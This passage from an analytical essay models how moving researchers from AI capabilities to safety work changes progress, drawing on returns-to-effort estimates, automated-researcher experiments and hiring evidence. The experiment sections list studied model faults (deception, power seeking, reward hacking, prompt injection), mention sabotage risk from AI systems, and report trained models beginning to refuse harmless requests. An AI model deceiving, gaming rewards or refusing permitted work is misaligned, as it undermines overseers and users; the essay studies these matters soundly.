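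Both values of σ come from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used differences in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how readily AI companies swap one for the other. According to Tadepalli, their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research computation and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

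The first of these results implies that researchers and chips are good substitutes, while the second implies that researchers can't do without large experiments, which get more expensive as the leading models grow. Which is closer to the truth depends on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could settle the question by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

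Tadepalli uses 0.61 in his calibration. He took it from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, where it can range from 0.17 to 0.83. The number describes how easily AI systems can replace human researchers across research tasks, which he says nobody has estimated directly. The table applies it to substitution between experiments and researchers, which is a further stretch.

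A researcher's departure matters less if the company can spend her salary on chips. If the company has divided its budget well, the last dollar it spends on salaries produces as much research as the last dollar it spends on chips. It therefore loses almost nothing by replacing a researcher of average value for her pay with chips that cost the same. The loss is larger if she was worth much more than her pay, or if the company can't get more chips.

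### From headcount to delay

Reaching a fixed milestone, such as a given level of software efficiency, takes a fixed sum of R^λ_c, so β does not affect δ, just as depletion did not affect the earlier nine-hour delay. When r is high, a cut in effort leaves software further behind on a given date, but software also improves more each year, and the two effects cancel.

The delay caused by a cut in research effort depends on how fast effort is growing. Suppose effort grows at a continuous rate of 30 per cent a year and someone permanently cuts all of it, both people and chips, by 10 per cent. The smaller field reaches any given size ln(1/0.9)/0.30 = 0.35 years later than it otherwise would, so it reaches a distant milestone about four months late.

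If the cut applies only to people and their share is a third, effort falls by 3.5 per cent and the delay is about six weeks. At the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues use, with effort tripling every year, the delay would be 12 days.

For a small cut and a milestone T years away, the delay elasticity is:

```
δ = s × (1 − e^(−λ_c g T)) / (g T)
```

Here g is the growth rate of effort. If effort doesn't grow, δ is s × λ_c. The table gives δ for a milestone ten years away and the delay from a 10 per cent cut.

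| Growth of effort | What is cut | λ_c | δ | Delay from a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | People and chips | 1 | 1.00 | 1.11 years |
| None | People only | 1 | 0.33 | 0.36 years |
| None | People only | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.18 years |
| 30% a year | People and chips | 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 years |
| 30% a year | People only | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 years |
| 30% a year | People only | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 years |

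The placeholder of 0.3 is about right for a field that has stopped growing, or for a cut that removes chips as well as people. For people leaving a growing field, 0.1 is a better guess, and using it reduces the advantage of moving a researcher over adding one from 6 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Even 0.1 may be too high for a single departure. The formula assumes that the field stays smaller by the same percentage forever, but one person is a shrinking fraction of a growing field. In the example, the 10,000 researchers become about 200,000 after ten years. If one of the original 10,000 leaves for the whole period, her absence delays the field by about nine minutes by the end. The delay would be 55 minutes if her absence made the field 0.01 per cent smaller throughout, for instance because she would have trained newcomers who went on to train others. If the field didn't grow, the delay would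 be almost three hours.

### A year of acceleration now

The same reasoning applies to speeding AI up. Suppose a breakthrough gives the world today the software it would otherwise have had in a year. Later capabilities then arrive less than a year early, because the breakthrough saves only the work the field would have done in the coming year, and a larger future field would do that much work in less time. If effort grows at 30 per cent a year, a dangerous capability that was ten years away arrives about three weeks early, and one that was five years away arrives about 14 weeks early.

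This is a reason to think that capabilities work done long before the dangerous period does less harm than it appears to, but it assumes that the supply of people and chips grows on a fixed schedule. An impressive product brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more of both. If the whole industry's growth depended on visible progress, and the breakthrough also brought staff and chips forward by a year, the capability would arrive a full year early. The actual speedup is probably between that and what a fixed schedule would imply, since chip factories and power stations take years to build even when investors are eager.

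### When AI does part of the research

AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, so progress in AI feeds back into effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no more people or chips. In their model it is if:

```
r × (extra research effort per unit of capability)
  × (extra capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1
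```

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past models gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training computation, and the paper assumes that better software has the same effect as more computation. When r is 1, the condition holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

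The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9 per cent. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that the company's AI model, Claude, made them about four times as productive. The paper spreads this gain over the 16 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. It concludes that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

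The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. According to the paper itself, the fourfold figure is an overestimate, and people are only one input to research. If labour's share is a third, making every researcher four times as productive raises total effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point. An average also would not show any recent increase.

The threshold could also be too high. The paper cites another estimate in which software becomes ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. If effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the paper's figure of 9 per cent. The conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore depends heavily on which growth rate is used.

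Some direct evidence suggests that AI systems run out of ideas sooner than people do. In an experiment by the evaluation organisation METR, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they can't establish how newer systems would do across AI research as a whole.

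Tadepalli's model requires that AI systems become cheaper to run quickly enough and that they take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The first condition is the tighter one in 80 per cent of the simulations. His choice of σ has little effect on the result, because with his other central values the second condition holds even if σ is 0.

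Feedback changes δ in a less obvious way. Suppose research effort is the contribution of people and chips, I, multiplied by A^φ, where φ is the strength of the feedback. Then:

```
growth rate of A = θ × (I × A^φ)^λ_c × A^(−β)
                 = θ × I^λ_c × A^(−(β − λ_c φ))
```

Feedback works like a reduction in β. The milestone takes less human work to reach, but still a fixed amount, so the formula for δ still holds and only T changes. If feedback brings the milestone forward from ten years to five, and I grows at 30 per cent a year without crowding, δ for people rises from 0.11 to 0.17. The delay from losing 10 per cent of researchers becomes a larger fraction of the wait, but it falls from 5.8 weeks to 4.8 because the wait is half as long.

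This assumes that people's share of the research stays at a third. If AI systems replace researchers instead of making them more productive, the share falls. If it falls to 10 per cent and the milestone is five years away, δ is 0.05 and losing a tenth of the researchers delays the milestone by only ten days. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research computation running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They found no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running these tools compared with salaries and experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how far people's share has fallen.

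## What is known about returns in safety research?

Safety research has no agreed unit of output, whereas capabilities research can use measures such as the computation a system needs to reach a fixed score. Even with such measures, estimates of returns in capabilities research are fragile. Nobody seems to have fitted a returns curve to a record of progress in safety research, so modellers who need one must rely on experts' judgement. The value of 0.5 for λ, the crowding exponent in the worked example, is therefore still a placeholder.

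### What could count as safety progress?

Publications are the easiest output to count. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that score a model's behaviour. The number of new benchmarks rose by 307 per cent in 2023, fell by 18 per cent in 2024 and fell more steeply in 2025. It fell while the field was growing, probably because people moved from writing new tests to refining old ones, an explanation the catalogue also gives. A count of new benchmarks leaves out that refinement, so it can make extra researchers appear to reduce output. It also gives every benchmark the same weight, although only 7 of the 195 are in the catalogue's "popular" tier and 137 have stale code repositories.

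Safety benchmark scores seem closer to what matters, but they can rise without any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models and compared it with the models' safety scores. MT-Bench, which people used as a test of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 79 per cent with the capability score, higher than the average correlation of 67.5 per cent between two capability tests. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model, and a returns curve based on such scores would attribute gains from extra computing power to safety research. The models in that study are now old, but *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and still found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings.

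One could instead count the failures that researchers fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that retrains models to reduce particular faults, such as political bias or flattering the user. A fall in a failure rate is concrete and easier to attribute to safety work. But the count depends on how finely researchers divide the failures, and it omits any that nobody has thought to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research can look compelling while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. In that case, the number of fixed failures would rise without any reduction in the danger.

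People care most about how much the research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement. In the discussion of the forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, one participant said that experts' probabilities of doom range from 99 per cent to 0.0001 per cent. Another expected much less disagreement about whether a particular model, used in a particular way, would cause a particular catastrophe. The first replied that nobody knows how to quantify that either. One suggestion was to ask instead whether a safety team is equally worried by two plans. Such a ranking could show that safety had improved, but a returns curve also requires knowing how much it had improved.

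The amount of effort is uncertain too. In the post *PSA*, two people who work in AI safety argue that almost nobody, themselves included, works directly on aligning superintelligence. If only 100 of the worked example's 1,000 safety researchers worked on this, one more would raise that effort by 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack". He thinks each leading researcher pursues a separate path and that assistants or research partners speed up that work only a little, so finding more leading researchers does little to shorten the time to a solution.

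If he is right, λ is close to zero. The better guess for δ is 0.1 when people leave a growing capabilities field. With that δ, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the value of moving a researcher from 1.02 to 1.2 times that of adding one. Five departures from capabilities would then be worth as much as one addition to safety, compared with 50 when λ is 0.5.

The usual reply is that separate searches still raise the chance that one of them succeeds. If n independent paths each have a 2 per cent chance of working before the deadline, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^n. The last column of the table instead assumes a 50 per cent chance that all the paths share a fatal mistake, and a 4 per cent chance of each path working if they don't.

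| Paths (n) | Chance of success, independent paths | Added by one more path | Chance of success, possible shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0 points | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6 points | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.7 points | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.3 points | 49% |

Adding researchers can be well worthwhile even if they never help each other, at least while there are few of them. But if all the paths might share a mistake, going from 50 paths to 100 raises the chance of success by only about 6 percentage points, because no number of paths can raise it above 50 per cent.

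Soares's claim was about time, and for time, λ depends on why a path takes as long as it does. Suppose each path has the same small chance of a breakthrough every year, so that one researcher would wait 500 years on average. Ten researchers would then wait 50 years and a hundred would wait 5, so λ is 1. Suppose instead that every path works but takes between 20 and 30 years, with every length in that range equally likely. The first of ten researchers would finish after 20.9 years on average and the first of a hundred after 20.1, so λ is about 0.02. In this second case, extra researchers would achieve nothing if dangerous AI were ten years away, because every path takes at least 20 years.

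The dispute is therefore partly about whether solving alignment needs luck or a long chain of thought that one person has to work through in order. A commenter replying to Soares compared researchers to explorers, who map a landscape faster in larger numbers until they start covering the same ground. A sign of such overlap would be even very productive researchers often finding that somebody had already tried their ideas. The commenter, speaking as an outsider, guessed that alignment hadn't reached that point.

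### A career model built on one guess

Someone considering a career in AI safety shared a spreadsheet on the Effective Altruism Forum estimating what that career would achieve. They put the alignment field's chance of averting disaster at 10 per cent in scenarios where safety work plausibly matters and AI would otherwise be misaligned. The first version of the spreadsheet divided this chance by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, and that an additional researcher should add less than the average, since 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would.

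The author then added a correction in which the marginal contribution decays exponentially as the field grows. The user sets the rate of decay by guessing what would happen if the field were half its size. Write h for the fraction of its chance of success that the field would keep. If the same exponential applies from the first researcher onwards, then:

```
next researcher / average researcher = x e^(−x) / (1 − e^(−x))
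where x = 2 ln(h / (1 − h))
```

For a field of 1,000 people, the average contribution is 1 in 10,000. The table shows what the next researcher adds relative to that average, for several guesses and for two other curves fitted to the same guess. The table uses headcount as a stand-in for total work.

| Half the field would keep (h) | Exponential decay | Logarithm | Power law | Chance added, exponential |
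|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 80% | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 1 in 54,000 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 1 in 182,000 |

The estimate of the next researcher's contribution depends more on the guess for h than on the choice of curve. Raising h from 60 to 90 per cent cuts that contribution by a factor of 12 with exponential decay, and by a factor of 4 or 5 with the other curves. Changing the curve with h fixed changes it by a factor of 3 at most. Few people could say confidently whether half the field would keep 70 or 90 per cent of its chance of success.

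The commenter preferred to estimate the benefit per doubling of all the work ever done, and thought the next doubling might cut the risk by 5 to 10 per cent of its current level. With 5,000 researcher-years already done, one more would then cut the risk by between 1 part in 69,000 and 1 part in 35,000. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down the curve at all. A brilliant researcher might have no chance of solving the problem alone while a whole organisation might succeed, in which case returns would increase for a time. A field half the size would then have less than half the chance of success, which a decaying exponential cannot represent.

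### Experiments with automated researchers

The most direct evidence so far on returns to effort comes from experiments in which AI agents attempt the same safety task several times with one condition changed, since nobody can rerun the history of alignment with twice as many people.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report an Anthropic study of ten faults in small open models:

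- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and posted the result where the other four could read it. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance the method closed. It combined several benchmarks, and a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The experimenters disqualified methods that clearly damaged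 the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed 82 per cent of the gap for deception but only 26 per cent for sycophancy. For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. It generally helped in conversations where an AI auditor tried to provoke the fault, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After this work, the early version scored 65 per cent for alignment on such an audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version.

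For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while the people earned $150 an hour. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people never saw any results and so couldn't revise their proposals, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

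All these results depend on the tests used. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2 per cent on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12 per cent on another. The check on general abilities was also loose. Performance at following detailed instructions fell for all ten faults, though never by enough to disqualify the winning method. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further extensive training on other tasks.

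### Do the experiments show diminishing returns?

Returns to time fell quickly within a run. On average, the agents reached 80 per cent of their final score in the first quarter. If progress had grown with the square root of the work done, they would have reached only half of their final score by then. A power law that fits the 80 per cent figure has an exponent of about 0.16, which makes growth close to logarithmic. The figure probably overstates how fast returns fall, because a run could stop early when scores levelled off, so the final stretch was flat by design.

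Two longer runs, in which 12 agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in larger models, give a less tidy picture:

| Model | Score after 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

The first run averaged 1.7 points per doubling of time up to the end of day one, 0.7 over the next two days and 2.7 after that. Logarithmic returns would have kept this figure constant. The second run averaged 4.5 and then 12, but its last 112 submissions brought no improvement, so it looks more like an S-curve with a ceiling. The ceiling was partly due to the experimenters, who rejected higher-scoring methods that agents found in both runs, mostly because the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

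The last few points of improvement in a benchmark score may also add little safety. For prompt injection, the auditor's danger rating fell from 8.7 for the untrained model to 2.5 for a middling method and 2.1 for the best one. For deception, the best method was no safer than the middling one. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each fault, and they leave open whether returns really flatten. The benchmarks may have stopped measuring anything useful by then, the small models may have been unable to get any safer, or returns may be logarithmic and only look flat on a linear scale.

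Longer runs are evidence about depletion, but the study provides only hints about crowding. The agents tended to converge on one approach, and 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy used variants of the same technique. Starting five agents from five different human ideas made their search for a jailbreak defence more varied, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

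Wen, Qiu and colleagues got a different result in an earlier experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which nine agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Agents assigned distinct directions progressed faster and finished with a higher score than agents that chose their own, which soon converged on a few approaches. The agents' best result recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost by relying on the weak model, compared with 23 per cent for two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods. But when the team tried one of the top ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

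These agents' efforts do add up in one sense, because the agents can build on each other's results. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading one another's findings on sycophancy, the best score over the first 150 methods fell from 23 to 17 per cent. However, each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than this six-point gap.

To estimate λ for such agents, experimenters would have to vary the size of the team. They could give one agent and a team of 25 the same problem and measure how long each took to reach a given score. The team would take a twenty-fifth of the time if λ were 1 and a fifth of the time if it were 0.5. At $4 an hour per agent, running 25 agents for 48 hours would cost about $4,800, excluding chips. The result would apply to tasks with a clear score, where researchers can probably build on each other's work most easily.

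### Additive and multiplicative models

The value of another safety researcher also depends on how human work combines with that of AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct and check the work of AI systems, so the value of AI labour depends on how well people understand the problem.

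```
additive          S = H + M
multiplicative    S = H × M
```

Suppose 1,000 people work on safety for ten years, and in the last year AI systems do the work of 990,000 researchers. If human and AI work simply add together, someone who joins for the decade adds 10 researcher-years to a total of 1,000,000, or 0.001 per cent. If the AI systems' useful output is instead proportional to the number of people able to supervise them, one more person in 1,000 raises it by 0.1 per cent, a hundred times as much.

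Under the additive model used in the earlier calculation, a hundredfold rise in safety labour made moving a researcher worth 7 times as much as adding one. Under the multiplicative model the ratio stays at 1.06, because the hire raises safety work by the same percentage as before. If the multiplicative model is right, it would make sense to train people now, even if most of the research will happen later.

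One participant expected any shortage of expert supervisors to be short-lived. He thought people would do more good by working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, because solving it would let every field use stronger models safely. Another participant had found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer himself, because otherwise he couldn't spot convincing wrong answers. On that view, a supervisor who doesn't understand the work could make the overall result worse.

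The Anthropic study offers some support for the additive model on tasks with clear scores. Thirty runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. But the agents in both groups had read the human literature, and people had chosen the faults and the tests. The multiplicative model seems more plausible where nobody can easily check the answer, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues is true of much alignment research.

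### Which field will AI speed up first?

A forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum predicts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. A tenfold speed-up means making ten years' progress, at today's pace, in one year. The author scored five areas of each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning easier to speed up. He combined his own judgement with ratings from three AI models and weighted the factors by importance.

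| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine work, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage by AI systems | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
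| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **6.5** |

Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model carry out long tasks, came first of the ten areas, and alignment theory came last. But two safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling untrusted AI systems, scored above research on pre-training, which needs a lot of computing power.

One critic thought the result depended mainly on the risk of sabotage, and pointed out that AI systems might not be plotting anything. The author replied that the conclusion would hold without that factor, and it would, since dropping it only narrows the gap from 1.2 points to 0.9. Two other factors matter more. Dropping clear feedback narrows the gap to 0.08 points, and raising the weight on computing power from 2.5 to 5.4 would make the two fields score the same. Given these scores, the forecast holds unless computing power deserves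 more than about twice the weight of clear feedback.

The same critic argued that feedback on capabilities will get slower. Once a model can do most tasks that take a week, it may take weeks to find out whether the next one is better, while many safety experiments will still need only minutes or hours. The argument doesn't apply to efficiency work, where the model's abilities stay fixed, or to pre-training, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. Chen and colleagues expect safety to have a similar problem, since harder faults may appear only after agents have worked for days. They think alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities as a result, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

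The author spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to give it little weight. The marks measure how suitable each area is for automation, so they rank the areas but don't show how long any lag would be. A lag of two months would matter far less than one of two years.

If capabilities research speeds up first, and the extra AI labour can fully replace people, one researcher's departure from it will affect the date about a tenth as much as it would now. With δ at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, the advantage of moving a researcher over adding one would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

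## How do retraining, replacement hiring and spillovers change the estimate?

Every comparison so far has assumed that a capabilities researcher who moves is as good at safety research as the average person already doing it, that nobody fills her old job, and that her safety work does nothing for capabilities. None of these is likely to be exactly true, so the comparison needs three more quantities:

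- τ is the mover's productivity in safety relative to the average safety researcher.
- ρ is the share of the lost capabilities work that a replacement restores.
- κ is the capabilities progress a safety researcher makes as a by-product, as a share of what an average capabilities researcher makes.

The mover now adds τ researchers to safety instead of one. Capabilities loses her but gets back ρ from her replacement and κ from her by-products, so its net loss is 1 − ρ − κ. In the model of safety work done before a deadline:

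```
moving one person          raises ln S by  τλ/n_s + (1 − ρ − κ) δ/n_c
adding an average person   raises ln S by  λ/n_s − κ δ/n_c

moving − adding = (τ − 1) λ/n_s + (1 − ρ) δ/n_c
```

If τ is 0.5, ρ is 0.8, κ is 0.1 and the worked example's other numbers stay the same, moving a researcher raises S by 0.0253 per cent and adding one raises it by 0.0497 per cent. Moving is therefore worth about half as much as adding. If τ is 2, moving is worth about twice as much as adding.

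| τ | ρ | κ | Moving ÷ adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.48 |

At these field sizes, the result depends on how well the mover's skills transfer to safety. Even if nobody replaces her, she must be at least 94 per cent as productive as the average safety researcher for moving her to be better than adding another safety researcher. With ρ at 0.8, the threshold is almost 99 per cent. κ does not affect the threshold, because the mover and the added researcher would both work in safety, with the same by-products. It affects only whether more safety research is worth having, and which kind.

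### How much skill carries over?

Scientists who change subject usually do less influential work afterwards. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the impact of researchers' new work fell steeply with its distance from their earlier work. The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). After large moves, researchers had more trouble getting published, and their papers were less likely to be among the 5 per cent most cited. Hill and colleagues found this decline across fields, career stages and levels of productivity.

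The penalty for changing fields persisted even when the new work was in urgent demand. Papers on COVID-19 had a high impact because so many people wanted information, but their impact still fell markedly the further the researchers had moved from their original fields. A capabilities researcher may therefore do worse in safety even if the world badly needs more safety research.

The penalty describes how research changes as people move further from their own past work, while τ compares a mover with the people already in the new field, so the penalty doesn't measure τ. Someone three times as productive as her average colleague could lose half her productivity and still have a τ of 1.5, if the averages in the two fields are comparable. Citations also depend on reputation, which a newcomer lacks even when her work is good.

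Changing fields carries a penalty even for people with little reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found that doctoral applicants who change discipline face a penalty at admission, and that those who enrol are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. It also found suggestive evidence that a letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline removes about three quarters of the admissions penalty. Some of the difficulty may therefore be in convincing people in the new field that one can do the work.

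Safety organisations also rely heavily on personal recommendations. MATS, a fellowship programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They found a candidate most persuasive if they had worked with her or a trusted colleague endorsed her. A capabilities researcher with no contacts in safety may therefore struggle to get a safety job, even if her skills would transfer well.

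Staying on the same topics can also hurt researchers when their field is changing quickly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that during the rise of deep learning, scientists who kept closest to their earlier topics lost impact. The popularity of their topics explained only about a fifth of the loss. If safety research is changing as fast, its current researchers' experience may be losing value, which would make it easier for newcomers to catch up.

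Moving from capabilities to safety may also require little retraining. A researcher who has trained large models can use many of the same tools to study their faults. An Anthropic recruitment post, *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, asked for a strong machine-learning background and said "No specific safety experience needed." According to MATS, AI companies largely use their own engineers to put safety methods into their products. Those jobs require years of software engineering, and nobody can learn the work outside the leading companies. For such a job, the capabilities engineer probably has a much higher τ than the biologist.

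Her advantage is less clear in research without a settled method. The interviewees thought the hardest skill to develop was "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and judge how much work they need. Someone who has learned which training methods will scale has a kind of research taste, but it may be a poor guide to which safety questions matter.

Retraining takes time as well. Suppose a mover spends two years learning before she produces anything, then works at the average rate. If a dangerous capability is ten years away, her τ over the whole period is 0.8. With four years her τ is 0.5, and with two she contributes nothing. People who can be useful at once therefore have a greater advantage when timelines are short, whichever field they come from.

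### Differences between people

An average safety researcher may be better than most of the people a team could hire. If the best tenth of the field produced half its output, each of the others would produce only 56 per cent of the average. The biologist might then also have a τ of about 0.5, and moving the capabilities researcher would be worth 1.02 times as much as adding the biologist. A team should therefore compare the two candidates with each other rather than compare one of them with the field's average.

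Seniority can raise τ a lot because supervisors are scarce in safety, as the MATS interviews confirm. Suppose a senior mover is half as productive as the average in her own research but can supervise three juniors whom the team would otherwise turn away. If each junior also works at half the average rate, her τ is 2. Supervising them requires being able to judge safety projects, so a senior engineer new to safety may not be able to supervise anyone in her first year.

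The value of a departure also varies between people. In a forum discussion about recruiting capabilities researchers into safety, one participant argued that fewer than 1,000 people are advancing general capabilities, and that a few companies and top universities make about 80 per cent of the progress. If 1,000 of the example's 10,000 capabilities researchers did 80 per cent of the work, each of them would do eight times as much as the average. If τ were 0.5, moving one of them would be worth 0.98 times as much as adding an average safety researcher if nobody replaced her, but 0.59 times as much if ρ were 0.8.

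Such people are probably the hardest to recruit. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that several prominent AI researchers had spent dozens of hours on the arguments about AI risk and remained unconvinced. He also noted that most researchers have well-paid, interesting jobs and would be reluctant to leave them.

People at the start of their careers seem easier to influence. In 2023, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety programmes, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25 per cent named a university group among the four main influences on their careers, and 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours. These percentages are probably too high, because the funder found many respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting. The survey is mostly evidence about how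 people enter the field, and it doesn't show how many established capabilities researchers would move if asked.

### Does someone else take the old job?

In a discussion about helping worried researchers leave capabilities work, one participant argued that losing a skilled researcher slows progress even if the company fills the post, because skilled researchers aren't interchangeable. This was a reply to a sceptic who had asked what would stop companies from hiring someone else when so many people want tech jobs.

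Both may be right, over different periods. Suppose the post stays empty for six months and the replacement then works at half speed for a year before matching her predecessor. The company loses a year of work in total, so ρ is 0.5 if the milestone is two years away and 0.9 if it is ten years away.

A replacement hired from a rival only moves the vacancy. For the field as a whole, what matters is whether higher pay draws new people into capabilities research or leads companies to make do with fewer. The standard economics of supply and demand gives, for a small change:

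```
ρ = q × e_s / (e_s + e_d)
```

Here e_s is the percentage by which the supply of capabilities researchers grows when pay rises by one per cent, and e_d is the percentage by which companies cut the number they employ in response to the same rise. The letter q stands for the productivity of the person who eventually fills the gap, relative to the researcher who left. If q is 1, a ρ of 0.8 means that supply responds to pay four times as strongly as demand does.

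The evidence on pay points to a high ρ. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) says the programme's grants are significantly below what its typical fellow could earn as an industry intern. Companies that can afford such pay probably won't cut many posts when salaries rise a little, so e_d should be low. They can also spend the salary for an unfilled post on chips. But if only a few hundred people can do a particular job, e_s will be low as well, at least until others learn it. The value of 0.8 is a guess, and is probably too high for rare specialists over a year or two.

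Replacement hiring does more damage if the new hire would otherwise have gone into safety. With a 10 per cent chance of this, the expected loss is 0.005 per cent of S, more than the 0.003 per cent the departure would add if the post stayed empty. Some people trained for safety do take capabilities jobs. Alumni of MATS have described their work as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic".

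A similar problem affects both options on the safety side. If a safety team has a fixed number of posts, a researcher who takes one displaces the next-best candidate and adds only the difference between their contributions. Some large organisations told MATS that headcount limits had stopped them from growing even when they had the capacity.

### A real transfer at Anthropic

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to strengthen security that Anthropic began in early April 2026. Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also moved some researchers from pre-training and reinforcement learning, two central parts of capabilities work, to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by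 early summer.

Anthropic's transfer of staff shows that a company can move many technical staff quickly when its managers decide to. The transferred staff already knew the company's systems, which outside hires would have had to learn. Anthropic says the results include fewer accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default.

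The episode doesn't test whether moving people is better than adding them. The 150 were product engineers, whose absence delays features more than it delays the next frontier model, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of researchers who moved. Nobody compared the transferred staff's output with that of experienced security staff or new hires, so τ is unknown. The company had paused much of the old work and expected people to return to it, so the episode is also weak evidence about ρ when someone leaves permanently.

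The effect on capabilities would have been too small to detect in any case. Even if all 150 had been capabilities researchers and nobody had done their work for three months, the worked example implies a delay of about ten hours.

### Should safety researchers avoid helping capabilities?

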